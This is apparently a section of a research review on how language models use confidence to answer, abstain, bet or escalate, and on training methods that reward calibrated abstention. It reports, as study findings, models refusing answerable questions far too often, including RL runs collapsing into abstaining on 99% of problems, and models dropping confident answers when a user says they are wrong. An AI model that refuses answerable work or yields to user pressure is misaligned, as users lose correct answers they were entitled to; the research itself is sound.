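In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that a model's confidence does affect its decisions, though RiskEval might suggest otherwise. They gave GPT-4o and three other models from 2024 and 2025 a thousand factual questions, each with four possible answers. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

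GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it skipped far better than their difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Abstaining raised its accuracy only from 64% to 69%, so it also skipped many questions it would have answered correctly.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B while it processed new questions. They took its average state on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracted its average state on 25 where it was unsure. They then added this difference to the model's state to push it towards high confidence, or subtracted it to push it towards low confidence. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any push, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

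This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but the test is partly circular. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probabilities the model gave to its best answer and to abstaining. We would expect a push built from that gap to change how often the model abstains, even if it had little to do with how likely the answer is to be right.

Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they followed it loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

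Gemma also needed a different prompt, because with the original wording it abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when it was free to choose. The results therefore show how models can behave with a suitable prompt rather than how they usually behave.

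### Thresholds, penalties and wording

The difference may arise because Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, while RiskEval gave them a penalty. A model told to abstain below 95% confidence only has to compare two numbers, but one told that a wrong answer loses 19 points must first calculate that threshold.

Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests should state a confidence threshold for answering. Most tests give no credit for abstaining, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Under their proposal, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining scores the threshold, for example 0.75. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains 0.25 and a wrong one loses 0.75, so the penalty ratio is 3 and the required confidence is 75%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues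 tested abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon tested how the wording affected twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often they abstained on the same 500 questions. The required confidence was 75% in every row except the one without a threshold.

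| Instruction | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Kalai's rule | 20% |
| The same rule, stated as point penalties | 24% |
| Kalai's rule, plus a request to be brief | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Kalai's rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Whether the prompt stated a threshold or a penalty made little difference in these models. Giving them the words "I abstain" in the prompt made a large difference, but it didn't make them follow the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the abstention rate (−0.8 percentage points) with those words in the prompt, and lowered it by 5.5 points without them. In eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the rate changed by at most 4.8 points with the words included.

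Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate any probability. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the chance that the answer was right, and asked it to give the answer or abstain. If that chance is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means the threshold has no effect, the small models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but how often they abstained on ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold.

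These results suggest that a model's confidence can affect which questions it skips, while the wording of the prompt mostly determines how many, so both findings can be true. Kumaran and colleagues described abstaining as asking an all-knowing "oracle" for advice, or told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". RiskEval also let the model abstain, but asked for its best answer and its confidence. A model could skip its least certain questions under both kinds of prompt and still abstain far too often under one and far too rarely under the other.

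Abstention rates alone can therefore be misleading. Someone who saw only the 91% might think the models abstained because an error would be serious, but they abstained just as often when it would be much less serious.

### Knowing how to gamble

A model might also fail to apply a penalty because it can't do the arithmetic. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best policy was to refuse every question. On GPQA, the three models refused only 7%, 42% and 6% of the questions, respectively.

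The researchers then replaced the science questions with four identical boxes, one of which held a prize. With the same points, the models refused 99%, 93% and 98% of the time. They calculated an expected value in 95 of 100 sampled replies about the boxes, but in only 4 of 100 sampled replies to the science questions. All four of those calculations were correct. The models could weigh a gamble but rarely did so while also solving a problem.

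Leaving out the calculation can also make a model too cautious. In one example from *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so the required confidence was 89%. The model's reply gave a confidence of 95%, which made answering worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55 points on average. The reply's reason for holding back was that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, but it didn't multiply the loss by its 5% chance. People make a similar mistake when they take a few points off their confidence "to be safe".

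Dividing the task into three separate requests helped. The model first answered the question, then stated its confidence, and only then saw the points and decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average score of six models on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question, though always refusing would still have been better. Asking for all three steps in a single request hardly helped, with an average of −3.43. The separate requests also improved scores on medical and general knowledge questions.

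This agrees with Kudum and colleagues' finding that code reviewers made better decisions when someone else applied the costs to probabilities the reviewers had already stated. The model also estimates its confidence without being given the penalty.

### Betting against one's own forecast

The gap between confidence and action also appears outside exams. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models. Each model was asked how likely various future events were, then shown the prediction market odds and given $100 to bet. A model that gives an event an 80% chance should bet on it if the market odds imply 60%.

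Each model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and some of the strongest, including the GPT models, bet against it more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so the rules of betting weren't the main difficulty. A model might reasonably move its forecast towards the market's after seeing the odds, but if it moves from 80% towards the market's 60%, it should still bet on the event, just with a smaller stake.

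In another test, the models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the link was only moderate, and close to zero for some models. When a user told them their answer was wrong, they sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted. GPT-4o was among the most consistent models here, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones.

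Being well calibrated barely predicted whether a model acted on its confidence. Across all the tests, acting on confidence had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with skill at the task. Correlations based on seven models are rough, but these fit RiskEval's results, where even a fairly well-calibrated GPT-5-mini kept answering.

### Deciding when to ask a person

In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models choose between acting on their own predictions and handing the case to a person. The models made predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and films. Each case came with a hint about how reliable the prediction would be, such as a rule that had been right 91% of the time.

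Every model escalated less when the prediction was more reliable, but the models had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the prediction was about 53% reliable, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91% reliable. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. A company that replaced one of these models with another from the same family could therefore unintentionally change how often its agent acts alone.

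The researchers also told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, so they should act only when at least 75% confident. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
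| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it was given the costs and allowed to reason about them. This result is more encouraging than RiskEval's, but the task was easier. The hint supplied the probability, so a model could compare the two costs with one multiplication and didn't have to judge its own answer.

### When nobody states the cost

Users who ask about a drug dose rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how models do when no penalty is stated. They collected 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer because they rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. AI judges compared the questions to estimate how much harm a failure on each one would do. Their ranking correlated fairly well (0.71) with that of 25 people.

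A right answer or a justified refusal earned 1 point, a needless refusal lost 2, and a wrong answer lost an amount L that depended on the question. For an answerable question, the required confidence is therefore (L − 2)/(1 + L). If L is 10, that is 73%, compared with 91% if refusing lost no points. The final score runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best. The table shows four of the 20 models, all given a general hint that they could refuse and run with extended reasoning turned off.

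| Model | Right on answerable questions | Refused the others | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 61% | 80% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 75% | 62% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 70% | 82% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) | 62% | 92% | 0.82 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was right much more often than GPT-5, but it also answered many more questions it should have refused, so its final score was no better. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest of all 20 models by refusing more. The ranking depends partly on the test's design, because half the questions called for a refusal and the penalty for a needless refusal was only 2 points. When Lei and colleagues raised that penalty to 8 or more, the ranking began to change noticeably.

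Reasoning for longer didn't reliably help. With the most reasoning instead of none, GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model of Sol, got more of the answerable questions right (77%, up from 61%) but refused fewer of the unanswerable ones (63%, down from 79%). In the escalation study, reasoning helped most when the prompt stated the costs.

Telling models to assess the risk before answering also had mixed results. For three of four models, this instruction worked less well than the simple hint that they could refuse. For Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, it was barely better than no instruction. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash did better with the risk instruction than with the hint.

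None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026, which may behave differently.

### Training with penalties

The obvious way to train a model to hold back is to use the same points as rewards: 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A perfectly rational agent would then answer only when its confidence exceeded the required level. In practice, training can instead produce a model that always abstains.

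*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains why. Suppose the model answers with probability σ, and training changes σ by adjusting an underlying number v. The effect of a small change in v on σ is proportional to σ(1 − σ). This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the same change in v then moves σ about 25 times less.

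A model that starts out answering everything, and loses points by doing so, quickly learns to answer less. Once it has almost stopped answering, the rewards can barely move it back. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, but the effect of that penalty weakens in the same way. The model can eventually recover, but only after an extremely long time.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports this kind of collapse in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on school mathematics problems. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. A penalty of about 3 for wrong answers sets the required confidence at 75%. The model's accuracy passed that level within 40 training steps, and it continued to answer 94% of the problems. A penalty of about 9 raises the required confidence to 90%. In two runs with that penalty, accuracy reached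 only 80% and 77% before the model stopped answering.

In both runs with the higher penalty, the model ended up abstaining on at least 99% of the problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Many of those would surely have been worth answering. So the model learned whether answering was worthwhile overall, which the penalty determined, rather than how to separate safe answers from risky ones.

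### Training a model to follow a threshold

Moon tried to avoid this by showing OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, the right decision for each training question. The right decision was to answer if the model's estimated chance of being right was above the threshold in the prompt, and otherwise to abstain. During training, the threshold was either 50% or 90%. A model that had learned the rule would answer fewer questions each time the threshold rose.

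| Threshold in the prompt | Answered after training on two thresholds | Answered after training on four |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

The model trained on two thresholds answered *fewer* questions at 30% than at 50%. Training on 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% corrected this, although this version also had 1.5 times as many training examples, which may have helped. But neither version was reliable. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both answer about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%. An operator who asked such an agent to be brief could unknowingly stop it from holding back when it was unsure.

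A rule outside the model is harder to break in this way. Moon asked the original model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes", and recalibrated that probability on questions with known answers. A program then submitted only the answers whose recalibrated probability was above the threshold. The program always submits fewer answers as the threshold rises, and for OLMo 3 it scored better than the trained decisions. At a threshold of 75%, it scored better than always abstaining when it had 200 or more labelled questions to learn from, but not with 100. At 90%, it scored slightly worse than always abstaining.

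The program depends on accurate recalibration. Moon fitted the recalibration on one set of trivia questions and used it on another set about less well-known subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the new questions and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

Training has worked better elsewhere. Moon trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same two thresholds, and it did better than always abstaining at a 75% threshold, which it had not seen in training. Moon also cites work in which models each trained for one fixed penalty did better than an outside rule when the penalty was high. Training for a fixed penalty may suit an agent whose stakes never change, but the agent would need retraining if they did.

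DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got the most complete success by training a model to write out the calculation. Their training examples took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in every case but one, where the two costs were exactly equal, even on films, a subject it hadn't trained on. The model had learned to apply a required confidence, but it still couldn't judge how confident it should be. When the researchers removed the hint, it made up an accuracy figure and chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

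### Training the stated confidence

In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed the Brier-based training that Rodriguez and Rohrbach set out to improve on. The model gets one reward for a right answer and another for a low Brier score on its stated confidence. Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best by stating its real chance of being right, however serious a wrong answer would be.

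Rodriguez and Rohrbach compared this method with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used Qwen2.5-7B, and all versions were right on 86% to 88% of the questions. When at most 5% of the answers given were allowed to be wrong, the model with ordinary training could answer none of the questions, while the model trained with the Brier reward could answer 34.7%.

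The Brier reward can also train a model to state the same confidence every time. Moon used a different method to train OLMo 3 to state better confidences, and two of the three versions gave 29% as their confidence for about 99% of their answers. The model was right roughly 29% of the time, so these versions were like the forecaster who states the base rate before every change.

The Brier-trained model in Rodriguez and Rohrbach's study did vary its confidence, but almost always in steps of ten points, which creates ties that no cut-off can separate. In their own method, which they published in November 2026, the cut-off comes from a batch of 384 answers to 12 questions. It is the lowest confidence that would keep the error rate within a chosen limit, such as 5%. Each answer then earns a reward that depends on its distance from this cut-off τ*:

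$$\pm\,|c-\tau^*|^p$$

The reward is positive if the answer is right and the stated confidence is above the cut-off, or if the answer is wrong and the confidence is below it. Otherwise it is negative. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 and p is 2, a right answer earns +0.04 with a stated confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 with 0.3. The method repeats this for several error limits and adds small rewards for using many different confidence values.

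On the Wikipedia questions, this raised the share that the model could answer at a 5% error rate from 34.7% to 74.7%. On other subjects, the share rose from 12.3% to 23.6%. Comparison across questions was essential on mathematics, where the 42.4% mentioned earlier fell to 0% when the method set each cut-off from the 32 answers to a single question. Removing either reward for varied confidence values also lowered the 42.4%, to 30.2% in one case and 20.1% in the other. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, the method raised the share from 0% to 58.2% on the Wikipedia questions but only from 0% to 0.7% on mathematics.

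However, stated confidences can rank answers well without being accurate probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the cut-off is again 0.5. Stating 60% earns 0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.002 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. So this part of the reward isn't a proper scoring rule and favours exaggeration. The complete method also includes the Brier reward, which favours stating the true probability, but removing it hardly changed the ranking. The model's stated confidences may therefore still need recalibrating.
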